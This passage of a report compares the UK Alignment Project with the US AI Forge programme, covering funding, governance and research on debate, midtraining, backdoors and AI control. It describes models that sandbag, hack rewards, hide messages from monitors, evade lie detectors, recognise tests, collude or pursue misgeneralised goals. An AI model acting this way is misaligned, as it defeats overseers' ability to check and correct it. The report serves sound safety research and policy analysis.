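OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft sell the kind of AI systems that the fund's researchers study. An AI company would probably welcome a project that made its chatbot more reliable, but it has less reason to welcome one that might conclude that its training method cannot produce a safe system. At the launch, before OpenAI and Microsoft had joined, City AM's *UK backs global AI safety plan with AWS and Anthropic* said that the fund's heavy reliance on corporate partners raised questions about its independence.

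OpenAI answered the objection when it announced its grant, saying that its money did not create a new selection process or influence the existing one, and only increased the number of "already-vetted, high-quality projects" that the fund could support. The order of events partly supports this account. AISI had published its research priorities, reviewed the applications and identified the promising ones before it sought more money, so OpenAI had no say as a funder in what researchers proposed or who made the shortlist. Renaissance Philanthropy, a non-profit, helps to administer the grant.

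That reply does not cover the companies that were in the coalition from the beginning. AISI's rules let every funder score applications by its own criteria, a right that the private partners in NSF's programme did not have. Anthropic and AWS could therefore have scored proposals, though they may never have done so. AISI has not published the funders' criteria or said which funders used them.

The project is weaker on publication than on selection. A scientist who finds something embarrassing about a company's model needs to be able to publish it, whoever paid for the work. AISI told applicants that any restrictions would depend on the type of project and the source of the money, and that projects with venture capital might face extra limits on commercially sensitive information. A rule that no company could delay or block a paper would have dealt with much of the objection.

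Kolter both advises the fund and sits on OpenAI's board, which is a further complication. He was an adviser from the launch, about seven months before OpenAI announced its grant. The advisers probably have only modest influence on research priorities, and a fund that excluded everyone with links to an AI company would lose many of the people who understand the subject. But OpenAI's assurance covers only its money and doesn't address the people it shares with the fund.

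There are good arguments for taking the money. Companies that profit from AI should arguably pay for research into its dangers, and without the February contributions AISI would have had to turn away projects it considered promising. OpenAI also argued that independent teams should develop ideas that would still matter if today's main methods stopped working, since its own researchers concentrate on work that needs access to its most advanced models. This division of labour is sensible, but the conceptual and theoretical work OpenAI recommends for outsiders is less likely than direct tests of its products to produce bad news about them.

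City AM reported a related concern that a voluntary coalition could not keep up with AI development while companies controlled access to the most powerful systems. A grant can pay for researchers' time and computing, but they still need a company's cooperation to examine the internal workings of its closed models, whether or not the company funds them. The coalition may make that cooperation easier to get, but it also gives researchers another reason to stay on good terms with the companies.

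Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud computing company Civo, made another criticism. He told Capacity that the UK should not depend too much on foreign technology giants with "undue influence" over its data (*OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project*, 2026). He welcomed the investment in research and did not accuse the companies of interfering with it. Boost has a commercial interest, because Civo sells the same kind of service as AWS and Microsoft.

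The published evidence suggests that the companies had little opportunity to steer the February awards, though the scoring and publication rules gave them somewhat more than a purely public fund would have. Nobody has pointed to a project that AISI rejected, or a paper that a researcher withheld, to please a funder. The risk of company influence would be easier to judge if the coalition published each member's contribution and which funder paid for which project.

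### The second round that did not open

When the government announced the 60 awards in February 2026, it said a second round was "due to open this summer", as did the AI Security Institute (AISI) in its own announcement. In March, AISI's *Our priority research areas*, a page on the project's website, still listed summer 2026 as the expected time for applications to reopen.

By August AISI had changed its plans. The notice on the front page of its site, *The Alignment Project*, now said that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expected to run other academic grant programmes. The notice gave no reason, and neither AISI nor the government appears to have given one elsewhere.

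A lack of money is one possible explanation. According to the same web page, the whole £27 million was awarded in the first round, so a second round would have needed a new commitment from the British government or its partners. AISI had already spent months raising the last £12 million. Some grants can run for two years, and AISI's partners may reasonably have been unwilling to pay again before the first projects had produced results.

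The break-up of DSIT in July may also have contributed, since applicants to the first round had used the department's online grants portal. It would have been hard to open a large international competition while the institute was moving to the Cabinet Office that summer. However, the break-up would explain a delay of a few months better than a decision to skip the rest of the year, and AISI could have opened applications in June, before the break-up.

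AISI was also losing its chief scientist. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving wrote that he was leaving for family reasons, to return to California and start a non-profit for alignment research. He did not connect his departure with the grants, but he had led the review of the first 800 applications and the search for more funders. AISI's alignment researchers also had 60 projects to supervise, typically with a monthly call, and a smaller or newly organised team could easily have decided that this was enough work for one year. All three explanations are guesses based on the timing, and all three could be true.

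AISI's August notice directed researchers to its general grants page for news of other programmes. As of May 2026, that page still described two older schemes, the Challenge Fund and the Systemic Safety Grants. The latter was AISI's first grant scheme, and it had closed to applicants after AISI chose 20 projects on how society can withstand AI-related failures in areas such as finance, healthcare and energy. No new call for alignment proposals appears to have followed by early December. AISI's promise of further "academic" programmes does not specify whether they will be about alignment, or whether the charities and companies that could apply in 2025 will be eligible.

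More than 700 applications failed, 41 of them after being shortlisted. In 2025, AISI told unsuccessful applicants that they could revise their proposals and apply again in a later round, which has not yet opened.

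## The research the Alignment Project pays for

The Alignment Project gave applicants a research agenda of eleven areas, which CIFAR (2025) listed in its call to Canadian researchers: information theory and cryptography, complexity theory, economics and game theory, probabilistic methods, learning theory, reinforcement learning, cognitive science, interpretability, benchmark design, post-training methods, and experiments on monitoring and attacking AI systems. The AI Security Institute divided the agenda by discipline so that specialists could start with questions in their own field. An economist, for example, can work on a problem about contracts without first reading the alignment literature.

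When the fund opened, UK AISI acknowledged that many of the questions were about scalable oversight, especially a method called debate. It said some areas had more detail because its own staff and collaborators had worked on them, not because they mattered more. Irving, for example, had proposed debate with colleagues in 2018.

### Debate, with a worked example

AI companies commonly train a language model by asking people which of two answers they prefer and making the preferred kind more likely. This works when people can tell a good answer from a bad one. The owner of the online shop can compare two replies to a customer, but if she can't read code, she can't compare two versions of a refund program. Rewarding the version that looks better may only teach the agent to write code that looks right. Scalable oversight is the problem of rewarding the right behaviour when people can't efficiently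 judge the work themselves.

In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a human judge, and training rewards the one the judge sides with. Researchers hope that a lie is harder to defend than to expose.

Suppose the shop made eight refunds last week, of £10, £20, £5, £40, £15, £30, £10 and £20. They add up to £150, but the agent reports £130. The owner has time to check only one payment record, so she asks the agent to split its total into two halves and asks a second AI system which half is wrong. The agent then has to split that half in the same way.

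| Agent's claim | How the agent splits it | Correct figures | Half the opponent challenges |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight refunds: £130 | £75 + £55 | £75 + £75 | Last four |
| Last four: £55 | £45 + £10 | £45 + £30 | Last two |
| Last two: £10 | £10 + £0 | £10 + £20 | Last one |

The owner now opens the record of the eighth refund, sees £20 instead of £0, and knows that the agent's total was wrong. She has checked three additions and one record. With 1,024 refunds she would need to check ten additions and one record, and with about a million, twenty additions and one record.

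The method works because a false total must have at least one false half, so an honest opponent can follow the error down to a single record. If the agent had told the truth, the owner would have ended up at a correct record whichever halves a dishonest opponent challenged.

Complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require, can show how much debate helps a judge. A judge with limited time can check some answers that she couldn't have found, such as a seating plan that keeps every pair of enemies apart. With debate, she can settle much harder problems. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, a paper from 2026, restates the main result, which is that debate can settle exactly the problems in a class called PSPACE if the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the size of the problem. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable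 amount of memory, however long it takes, such as working out whether a player can force a win in a long board game.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that the judge doesn't need to read the whole debate. For any problem efficient debate can decide, the number of bits she needs to inspect grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size, so doubling the problem adds a roughly fixed amount to her work, as it did with the refunds.

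### The weak assumption

The 2018 result assumes that both debaters play perfectly. That is easy with refunds, because the opponent can add them up, but in many arguments nobody knows where the error is. In human trials at OpenAI in 2020, according to UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*, dishonest debaters could win with ambiguous language or with "obfuscated arguments", which are long arguments whose flaws are hard to find.

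For example, the agent might write a new refund program and give a 1,000-step argument that the program will never pay anyone twice. The opponent might have good reason to think the conclusion is false but be unable to tell which step is wrong. If the owner insists that the opponent name one, it has to guess, and she will probably find nothing wrong with the step it picks.

For some years researchers had provably correct methods only for limited classes of problems. According to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), the promise of breaking down very complex problems "remained in doubt". In 2025 Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed prover-estimator debate. One system, the prover, breaks its argument into steps. The other, the estimator, gives each step a probability of being true instead of naming a flaw. The prover can then dispute one of the estimates, and the debate continues on that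 step.

In the refund example, the estimator could give every step a probability of 99.9%. If the steps are independent, the chance that all 1,000 are true is only about 37%. The estimator can therefore give the conclusion a low probability without finding the error, and a prover that can't locate the error will struggle to show that any estimate is far off.

But the same arithmetic can hurt an honest prover. Suppose the program is sound and all 1,000 steps are true. The estimator could still give each step 99.9%, and the conclusion would again come out at 37%. The prover would have to convince the owner that 99.9% should have been 100%, which is very hard.

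The theorem therefore assumes stability, meaning that small errors in the estimates do not change the conclusion much. According to the summary in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), an honest debater can win under this assumption with computing resources comparable to a dishonest opponent's. An honest prover can make its argument more stable by offering several independent pieces of evidence, such as the bank's records, the shop's own log and emails from customers. If the log was copied from the bank's records, though, it is not independent evidence.

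UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* calls for research into when evidence is independent, and acknowledges that most real computations will contain at least one unstable step. Independence looks like the weakest part of the theory, because whether two pieces of evidence share a source is a fact about the world that a proof can only assume. The agenda also has more technical gaps. The estimator needs more computing power than the prover by a certain factor, and the proof that a suitable estimator exists relies on an algorithm that could take exponential time.

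Even where the assumptions hold, the guarantee allows a small share of errors. A 1% error rate across 10,000 refunds would mean 100 mistakes, which a shop could survive. It would be much worse if a misaligned system could choose which 100, or if one mistake were enough to cause a disaster. The guarantee also depends on training having gone far enough, and UK AISI's *Learning Theory* asks how to detect that it has. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* argues that learning should be central to research on scalable oversight.

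A correct answer may still be unsafe. If a hundred different refund programs all pass the owner's checks, a misaligned agent could choose one with a loophole it might use later. AISI wants methods that force a model to choose among acceptable answers at random. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* describes a related danger, in which debaters behave honestly but their arguments still disclose information that they should withhold.

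Experiments give debate some support. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reviews three studies from 2023 and 2024 that compared debate with consultancy, in which a judge hears from a single adviser. Judges were more accurate with two debaters than with a consultant who argued for the wrong answer half the time, though such a consultant is fairly easy to beat. According to UK AISI's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning*, researchers have found it difficult to show benefits from longer debates, even with the most advanced models. Nobody had tested prover-estimator debate on people when AISI wrote its agenda. UK AISI does not expect proofs to be enough by themselves and plans to combine them with evidence from models' behaviour and internal workings.

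### Better judges and better incentives

Debate also needs a judge whose mistakes are not too predictable, which is why the agenda includes cognitive science. If five people each judge an answer correctly 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote will be right about 84% of the time. But if they all fall for the same trick, the vote is no more accurate than one person's judgment. People tend to share biases, so adding judges may help less than it would if their mistakes were independent.

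UK AISI asks whether training improves if developers give more weight to confident judges, let judges discuss their answers, or let them question the model. It also wants to know when people ignore an AI assistant that could help them and when they follow it blindly. Psychologists have studied similar questions about juries, experts and crowds for decades, but have rarely applied the results to AI training. AISI has since identified five bottlenecks in human supervision, including limited attention and disagreement about values.

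Economists often study people who must rely on an agent with different interests and better information, which is roughly the shop owner's position. UK AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory* gives the example of contracts that pay an agent a fixed share of the results. Such a contract is the best choice when the owner does not know everything the agent can do, but the proof assumes that no available action could harm her severely. AISI wants to know what arrangement is best without that assumption.

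Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and colleagues have one of the grants in this area. According to the AI Security Institute, they are studying how an AI system's behaviour adapts to its users' preferences, and how developers could shape that behaviour by choosing what the system remembers and forgets. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (2026), a paper by Bergemann and colleagues, has nearly the same title as the project and is probably one of its first results.

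In one of the paper's examples, an AI system's payoff is −(a − θ − b)², where a is the action it takes, θ is the right action and b is its bias. If the right refund is £20 and the bias is £5, the system maximises its payoff by refunding £25. The designer doesn't know how biased or how capable the system is, and a capable system may hide its abilities (sandbagging). Bergemann and colleagues prove that if more capable systems are also less biased, the designer can do as well as if she had known both from the start.

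That is the convenient case, however, and people who worry about loss of control mostly worry about systems that are very capable and badly misaligned. The paper also describes a method for groups of AI systems, which compares each system's report about itself with the others' reports so that systems gain from being honest, then sets rewards that cancel out the private gain from disobeying. This would presumably fail if the systems agreed to lie together, and AISI lists collusion among AI systems as an open problem.

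### What training teaches a model

A model's training examples cover a limited range of situations, and many different rules can fit them but lead to different behaviour elsewhere. If the shop agent has only seen complaints that employees answered before closing, it could learn either to help the customer or to get the complaint closed. Learning theory studies which rule a model is likely to learn and how the training method affects this. AISI would like a theory that can predict harmful tendencies before a developer pays for a full training run.

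Three Stanford projects relate to this problem. In one, according to Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*, Ben Van Roy is developing a general mathematical model of how training can produce a misaligned system that poses a catastrophic risk. John Duchi leads another, with Van Roy and Ramesh Johari, on what data AI agents need to reflect people's honest preferences.

The third project, by Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli, concerns optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's internal numbers during training. With current optimisers, it is hard to predict which of many possible solutions a model will reach. Silverstein and a colleague designed an optimiser called Energy Conserving Descent, whose results should follow a known probability distribution. The team will test it on larger models, then try to use it to steer training towards complex, aligned solutions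 and away from simpler, misaligned ones. The project may well make training more predictable without managing to steer it towards aligned solutions, since someone would still have to identify which solutions are aligned.

Few results from the fund had appeared by early December 2026, less than ten months after AISI announced the awards. The most detailed so far is *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026), an experimental paper that acknowledges Alignment Project funding. It tests alignment midtraining, in which a model reads many documents about how it should behave, mixed with ordinary text. Developers hope this will teach the model good motives before they train it on specific tasks.

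The researchers, most of them at the British non-profit Arcadia Impact, invented a world in which an AI dispatcher chooses one of five ships for a trading run. One set of documents described dispatchers who followed a charter of seven rules, and another described dispatchers who maximised profit. The researchers gave each model one of these sets, then trained it on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. They then tested it on cases in which the two led to different choices.

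Each model was trained on 190 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of midtraining text. In the main comparison, a model trained on documents about the charter followed it 90% of the time, and a model trained on documents about profit chose profit 92% of the time. But when the researchers replaced only 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) with ones that favoured the opposite motive, these rates fell to 13% and 46%.

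In conversation, the charter model still described and endorsed the charter about as often as before, even though it now usually chose profit. A developer who only asked the model about its values would have missed the problem.

Baines and colleagues also tested whether a model would follow rules it had read about but never practised. They trained it on examples of five of the seven rules and tested it on the other two. Midtraining raised its success on those two from 19% to 53% in their largest model, and from 26% to 37% in a smaller one. The gain shrank when the midtraining documents only described these two rules and did not show a model following them. When they replaced training on examples with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, the effect of midtraining fell from 34% to 8% in a model that answered without written reasoning.

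Developers cannot demonstrate the right behaviour for every situation, and these results weaken the hope that written principles will cover the rest. But the setting was artificial, and the models received much less training after midtraining than a commercial model would. The researchers accept that their methods may not match what leading companies do. Still, the 2% result is worrying, because a company with millions of training examples could easily have a few thousand that reward the wrong thing.

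Linglong Kong at Amii, an AI institute in Alberta, is studying the failures that occur when rewards go wrong. One is reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task, as the shop agent did. Another is emergent misalignment. In 2025 researchers found that training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as code full of bugs, could make it behave badly in unrelated areas. Kong will test whether a statistical method can correct such behaviour through further training while a model is in use. His grant, one of the four Canadian awards of C$165,000, includes access to specialised computing, according to Amii (2026).

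Developers could also rely less on human judgement. UK AISI's *Methods for Post-training and Elicitation* includes work on consistency training, which rewards a model for giving answers that agree with each other. For example, a model that reports a complaint as answered should not also list it as open. In one 2025 experiment, consistency training worked nearly as well as training on human labels. But a model's answers can all agree and still be wrong. AISI wants to be able to identify in advance which methods of this kind could make a model misaligned.

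### Hidden and rare behaviour

A model could also behave well in every test and badly afterwards. Cryptographers have long studied the limits of detection. In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser, who now advises the fund, and colleagues showed how to plant a backdoor in a model so that nobody could efficiently detect it. Their construction needs a network with a special mathematical structure. In *Information Theory and Cryptography*, UK AISI asks whether a more general construction exists, and how much secret information a model could hide in ordinary-looking text. This would defeat monitoring that relies on reading what a system writes.

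Interpretability researchers study the model's internal activity instead. If the shop agent falsely reports that it has answered every complaint, they want to know whether it is lying or mistaken. Existing lie detectors look for patterns in this activity, but they may confuse an intention to deceive with a statement that happens to be false. UK AISI's *Interpretability* asks whether such detectors will work on more capable models, and whether a model trained against a detector will learn to evade it.

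The agenda also covers how to detect and prevent test awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Sahar Abdelnabi, whose earlier work on the subject is cited in the agenda, now has a grant with Maksym Andriushchenko and Jonas Geiping to study it at the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen, Germany. The grant pays for five full-time researchers over two years, according to the ELLIS Institute (2026). If models often recognise tests, good test results are weaker evidence of how the models will behave in use. This would affect AISI's own evaluations as well as companies' tests.

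Rare failures are hard to find even when nothing hides them. If an agent does something dangerous once in a million tasks, a test of 10,000 tasks has about a 99% chance of missing it. Bei Jiang, Kong's colleague at Amii, will adapt statistical tools from fields that deal with rare events to estimate such risks in language models. Engineers face a similar problem when they estimate the height of a hundred-year flood from a few decades of records. Jiang's grant has the same terms as Kong's. Two researchers at the Vector Institute in Toronto received the other Canadian awards.

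The risk is harder to estimate if a model misbehaves selectively. UK AISI's *Probabilistic Methods* warns that a system might misbehave only in the very rare cases where human supervision is sure to fail. Methods designed for natural events such as floods may underestimate this risk, because the timing of a flood doesn't depend on whether anyone is measuring the river.

LawZero's project, Scientist AI, tries to avoid the problem by building a system that explains and predicts but has as few goals of its own as possible. Bengio and colleagues set out the idea in 2025. Reinforcement learning usually pushes a model towards the answer with the highest score, which encourages it to exploit mistakes in the scoring. Bengio's approach would instead train a model to produce explanations in proportion to their scores. If one explanation scores three and another scores one, the model should give the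 first three-quarters of the time and the second a quarter, so that how often it gives each explanation reflects its uncertainty.

LawZero's funded work has two parts. The first tracks where information on the web comes from and how reliable it is. For example, the system should learn that a manufacturer calls a toaster safe, rather than that the toaster is safe. In the second part, one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, to reduce the risk of deception or a hidden agenda.

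This is one of the more ambitious projects because it would replace the usual design of an AI agent instead of adding a safeguard to it. But researchers have no efficient way to check that a large model produces explanations in the right proportions, and exact calculations of this kind can take exponential time. Readable language could also carry hidden messages, which is the problem AISI has asked the cryptographers to work on.

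Alongside this research, the agenda invites work on AI control, such as ways to monitor and restrict systems that developers do not fully trust.

### How much of the research is about misalignment

All 60 projects count as misalignment research by AISI's standard, which required each to help either design AI systems that do not attempt dangerous actions or stop systems that do. That standard is too broad to separate alignment from general reliability, because almost anything that makes AI more predictable could meet it.

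The table uses a narrower rule. A project counts as work on misalignment if its stated question is about how AI systems come to have, hide or act on unintended goals, or how to give them the right goals. A project counts as work on general reliability if its question would be much the same for a system that already had the right goals.

| Project | Main question | Category |
|---|---|---|
| LawZero | Can an AI system reason well with little agency? | Misalignment |
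| Bergemann and Morris | Which rules and incentives work for a biased AI system? | Misalignment |
| Van Roy | How does training produce a dangerous misaligned system? | Misalignment |
| Duchi, Van Roy and Johari | What data do agents need to reflect people's preferences? | Misalignment |
| Kong | Can further training correct reward hacking and deception? | Misalignment |
| ELLIS Institute | Can models tell when someone is testing them? | Misalignment |
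| Baines and colleagues | Can documents give a model lasting motives? | Misalignment |
| Silverstein and Ganguli | Can training become more predictable? | General reliability |
| Jiang | How can testers estimate very rare failures? | General reliability |

By this rule, seven of the nine projects are about misalignment, and the other two are borderline. Silverstein and Ganguli hope to eventually steer models towards aligned solutions, and Jiang's methods might catch deliberate misbehaviour as well as accidents.

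The same proportion may not hold for all 60 projects. AISI chose three of the nine to illustrate the range of the fund, and most of the others are known through announcements by the researchers' own institutions, which had reason to emphasise alignment. If the nine are all separate awards, between seven and 58 of the 60 projects (12% to 97%) are about misalignment. The true figure is probably well above 12%, because AISI's reviewers rejected proposals that did not show a clear understanding of the alignment problem.

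None of the nine projects is mainly about debate, although LawZero's pair of components resembles debate. AISI's preference for its own line of research therefore seems to have influenced its published questions more than the projects it is known to have funded.

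## AI Forge: the US defence-led programme

On 23 July 2025, a week before AISI opened the Alignment Project, the White House released America's AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's list of AI policies. The plan recommended a research programme on some of the same problems, "led by DARPA in collaboration with CAISI" and NSF. It would cover interpretability, AI control and adversarial robustness, which is a system's ability to work as intended while someone attacks or manipulates it.

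The recommendation was a single sentence with no budget or deadline. The three agencies took just over ten months to turn it into a public programme, AI Forge, which they announced on 1 June 2026.

### An agenda from the military and the AI companies

DARPA held a workshop in January 2026 to choose the research questions. Eight leading AI companies took part, along with the chief AI officers of more than 15 agencies from the intelligence community and the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. DARPA's *AI Forge*, the programme's first research report, describes the resulting 15 challenges as a consensus but does not name the companies.

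DARPA's account of the workshop does not mention university researchers, who would do the work. The questions seem to have come mostly from the agencies that would use the AI systems and the companies that would sell them, whereas AISI's agenda came from its own alignment researchers and their collaborators. An advantage of a military agenda is that someone is waiting for the answers. But few people at such a workshop would have had a reason to ask whether some systems are too dangerous to use.

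DARPA's programme announcement, *AI Forge* (2026), says that companies neglect many of the most important AI problems in national security because the solutions have no immediate commercial use. Alur and colleagues made a similar case for public funding after NSF's 2025 workshop. The argument is strong for some of DARPA's examples, such as an agent that must handle data at several levels of secrecy. It is weaker for others, such as getting agents to do what their users intend, because banks and hospitals want this too and the companies that sell them agents already study why agents sometimes fail to do it.

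Matthew Marge, DARPA's programme manager for AI Forge, pointed out that companies have the largest models and the most computing power, while universities have people who can spend time on basic questions. Some research needs both. DARPA hopes that university teams will show which methods work, so that companies can invest in them at less risk.

The agencies also want more people to use AI, and they expect shared early research to speed up its adoption by companies and federal agencies. Erwin Gianchandani, who heads NSF's technology directorate, said in NSF's announcement that AI Forge "will propel advancements in AI capabilities". In its earlier programme, NSF had been warier of research that mainly improved performance.

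### Who decides and who pays

AI Forge is a forum in which universities, AI companies and government bodies identify, fund and manage research by university teams, according to NSF's *AI Forge*. The non-profit Riverside Research administers the forum, and the software company GovSignals runs its website. The website's *About AI Forge* page describes how to get an award.

Suppose a professor wants to find out why agents like the shop's close complaints without answering them. Her university first joins the forum, and Riverside Research sends the forum's members the call for proposals. She submits an abstract of up to five pages on one of the challenges, with a letter of endorsement from her university. Riverside Research passes it to the AI Forge Governing Council, which picks teams to present their ideas at a Pitch Day. If the council then chooses her project, Riverside Research negotiates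 a subcontract with her university. Her research award, called a Project Venture, lasts 12 months and ends with a demonstration to the council.

The Governing Council therefore picks the finalists and the winners, and sees the results. DARPA does not appear to have published a list of the council's members, so outsiders cannot tell whether AI companies vote on projects. In its published answers for applicants, GovSignals mentions a technical review but not who carries it out.

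The companies have some influence because they helped choose the challenges. DARPA also tells them that by joining they can "help shape the verification infrastructure" for the next generation of AI. Companies know their own systems best, and DARPA would struggle to design realistic tests without them. But the companies would also benefit from tests that their products pass easily, which is a good reason to publish the council's membership.

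It is also unclear who pays for the programme. GovSignals lists 13 government sponsors but gives no funding figures, and some may contribute only advice. Eleven are defence or intelligence bodies, including the Army, the Navy, US Cyber Command and IARPA, the intelligence agencies' counterpart to DARPA. The other two, NSF and CAISI, are civilian.

Each university can submit one abstract per cycle, whether it is Carnegie Mellon, which has a machine learning department, or Sam Houston State University. The rule spares the council from handling as many applications as the 800 that AISI received, but it leaves much of the selection to the universities. A professor has to persuade her own administration that her idea is better than her colleagues' before AI Forge sees it. A university might well prefer an established defence laboratory to a theorist with an unusual idea about alignment. The rule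 is less harsh because researchers can join any number of teams led by other universities.

### The awards

DARPA announced awards of $750,000 to $3 million or more in its request for information to universities, *AI Forge Program* (2026), and said it expected to make several each year. The cap on awards in the first cycle was $1.5 million.

That sum has to cover salaries, student stipends and tuition, travel, subcontractors and the university's overheads. If a university charges overheads of 55% of a project's direct costs, a $1.5 million award leaves about $970,000 for the research. Teams pay their own travel costs to attend Pitch Day.

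Computing costs do not count towards the cap. Applicants estimate how much cloud computing or access to commercial models they need, and AI Forge sets no fixed limit on these for a project. A group that studies a small model may need very little computing, while one that retrains a large model many times could spend more on computing than on staff.

The total budget is unknown. If "several" awards means five a year at the first-cycle cap, DARPA would spend $7.5 million plus computing, less than the $10.9 million that NSF awarded in the first round of its earlier programme. If it means ten, DARPA would spend $15 million plus computing.

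DARPA wants to move quickly. It asked universities whether they had ever signed a government subcontract within 30 days of selection, and asked those that had not to explain which of their rules had prevented it. But a year is short for university research. It suits an experiment with a ready team and existing software better than a new mathematical theory, which may produce nothing to demonstrate after 12 months.

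### Who can take part

Only US universities and military academies can apply. National laboratories and other federally sponsored research centres cannot take part at all. Companies and consultants can work as a university's subcontractors if Riverside Research approves, and a non-profit such as Redwood Research could presumably join a project in the same way. LawZero, which has one of AISI's grants, could not have applied.

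The lead researcher must spend at least 20% of their time on the project. Leaders and co-leaders must be US citizens or permanent residents. DARPA originally expected to apply the same rule to all key staff, but has since told applicants that a foreign academic with a work visa can be a project's technical lead, though not its official leader or co-leader.

Every foreign participant, including permanent residents, must submit two forms and two identity documents, and needs approval before taking part in the pitch stage. This could be an obstacle for AI laboratories at American universities, which employ many people from abroad. AISI accepted researchers of any nationality.

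By late August 2026, 129 institutions had joined, including MIT, Yale, Harvard, Berkeley and the military academy at West Point, but not Stanford or Princeton. Stanford researchers have three of the known Alignment Project awards, so some Americans with UK funding to study misalignment could then take part in the US programme only through another university's team.

AI Forge expects winners to release their results under a permissive open-source licence, which lets anybody use, change and sell the work. This helps DARPA get companies to adopt the methods, and secret safety techniques would do little for the rest of the field. It is still surprising for a defence programme, because foreign armed forces could use the work too. Proposals must also qualify as fundamental research, which is federally funded work that scientists can normally publish. But DARPA asked universities whether they could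 support classified research, so it may want restricted projects later.

### The first 15 challenges

The table describes the 15 challenges of the first cycle in plain words.

| Group | Subject | Main question |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Causes inside a model | Which internal mechanisms lead to a decision? |
| Interpretability | Failures after many steps | What went wrong, if nobody can look inside the system? |
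| Interpretability | Automated explanations | Can software explain a model without making up a plausible story? |
| Interpretability | AI agents | Why did an agent take this series of actions? |
| Interpretability | Scientific discovery | How can people check research that is beyond their own expertise? |
| AI control | Steerability | Can a model tell when it should stop and ask? |
| AI control | Provenance | Where did each part of a system come from, and what has changed? |
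| AI control | Containment | How can operators limit an agent they may not be able to trust? |
| AI control | Correction during use | How can operators redirect an agent that goes off course? |
| AI control | Predictive testing | Which tests predict how an agent will behave in use? |
| Adversarial robustness | Corrupted training data | Can a model stay reliable if some of its data is malicious? |
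| Adversarial robustness | Adaptive attackers | Which defences work against AI that keeps probing for weaknesses? |
| Adversarial robustness | Groups of agents | Can a group keep working after an attacker takes over some members? |
| Adversarial robustness | Continual learning | Can a system learn from new data without absorbing an attack? |
| Adversarial robustness | Measurement | Which robustness tests can officials rely on? |

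The first interpretability challenge is to distinguish causes from correlations. If one part of the shop agent's network becomes active whenever the agent closes a complaint unanswered, that part may cause the false closures, or it may only respond to the customer's anger. To find out, researchers can switch it off and see whether the false closures stop. According to DARPA, many current methods reveal only correlations, and experiments that establish causes are still mostly academic demonstrations. DARPA wants causal methods that let an operator predict how a model will behave under stress.

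Experts cannot examine every model by hand, so automation could help. But automated explanations could be fluent and still have little to do with what the model did. An operator who believed them would trust the system too much, which would leave her worse off than if she had no explanation. DARPA therefore wants teams to check automated explanations continuously.

The challenge on scientific discovery is close to AISI's interest in debate. DARPA suggests using scalable oversight and AI judges for research that people cannot check themselves, and wants tests of whether those judges are reliable. A researcher proposing work on debate could probably apply under this challenge, although it is listed as interpretability.

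The robustness challenges are less closely related to alignment because they assume an attacker. A tiny number of malicious files in a huge training set can give a model a backdoor, and DARPA doubts that anyone can check all the data. It wants tests that detect a backdoor from the model's behaviour, even if nobody finds the files.

DARPA takes the position in its report that the military benefits of continual learning, in which systems learn during use, outweigh the risks, and it asks researchers to make such systems secure. The report offers little encouragement to scientists who suspect that these systems are too hard to supervise.

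### Unintended goals

Unlike CAISI's mandate, AI Forge's first report mentions misalignment, mainly under AI control. DARPA defines AI control as techniques for building systems that "reliably execute human intent", which is close to the usual definition of alignment. Alignment researchers generally use "control" more narrowly, for ways to keep a system within bounds even if its goals are wrong. DARPA's control challenges include both kinds of work.

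The steerability challenge covers two ways a system can end up with the wrong goal. The first is goal misspecification, in which the developer's instructions or rewards do not express what she wants. The shop owner made this mistake when she wanted satisfied customers but asked for fewer open complaints.

Goal misgeneralisation can happen even if the rewards are right. Suppose the owner checks every complaint herself and rewards the agent only when it has solved the customer's problem. In all her training examples, customers whose problems were solved wrote back to say thank you, so the agent learns to pursue thank-yous. Later she lets it hand out £5 vouchers, and it discovers that a voucher will get a thank-you even from people whose parcels never arrived.

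DARPA describes misgeneralisation as a learned capability that works in training but fails in a new situation. This misses its distinctive feature, which is that the agent remains capable but pursues the wrong goal. The shop agent, for example, is now extremely good at getting thank-yous. A driving system that has never seen snow just drives badly, and more examples of snow may be enough to fix it. A team could meet DARPA's description by working only on failures like the one in the snow, without ever studying agents like the shop agent.

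DARPA's proposed remedy is a model that accurately estimates its own uncertainty and requests human guidance when the stakes are high. A simple way to decide when to request guidance is to compare the expected cost of a mistake with the cost of a check. Suppose an agent estimates a 95% chance that a refund is correct, and a check costs £2 of the owner's time. For a £20 refund, the expected cost of a mistake is 5% of £20, or £1, so the agent should go ahead. For a £2,000 refund, the expected cost is £100, so it should request a check.

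This works only if the agent is uncertain about what the owner wants. An agent that is trying to get thank-yous can be certain, and correct, that a voucher will produce one, so it has no reason to ask unless it doubts that the owner wants thank-yous. DARPA includes cases in which an operator's intentions change, but an agent that misunderstood them from the beginning is harder to deal with.

Asking for guidance also takes time. The same report states that national security requires AI systems that can act faster than traditional human oversight allows, which a system cannot do if it has to wait for an answer. As a compromise, DARPA suggests in its containment challenge that people approve only the riskiest actions in advance and check others later or by sampling. This seems sensible for office work, but in combat the riskiest decisions may also be the most urgent.

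In the containment challenge, DARPA assumes that an agent may be untrustworthy. Its reasons include misalignment, in which "the agent's learned goals diverge from operator intent", and unexpected behaviour that can emerge during long, complicated tasks. DARPA wants strong evidence that limits on such an agent will hold without making it useless. It also wants limits on AI systems that do scientific research, where a misbehaving system could cause physical harm. This is AI control in the narrower sense, and a similar project could have applied to the Alignment Project.

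### Agents that recognise a test

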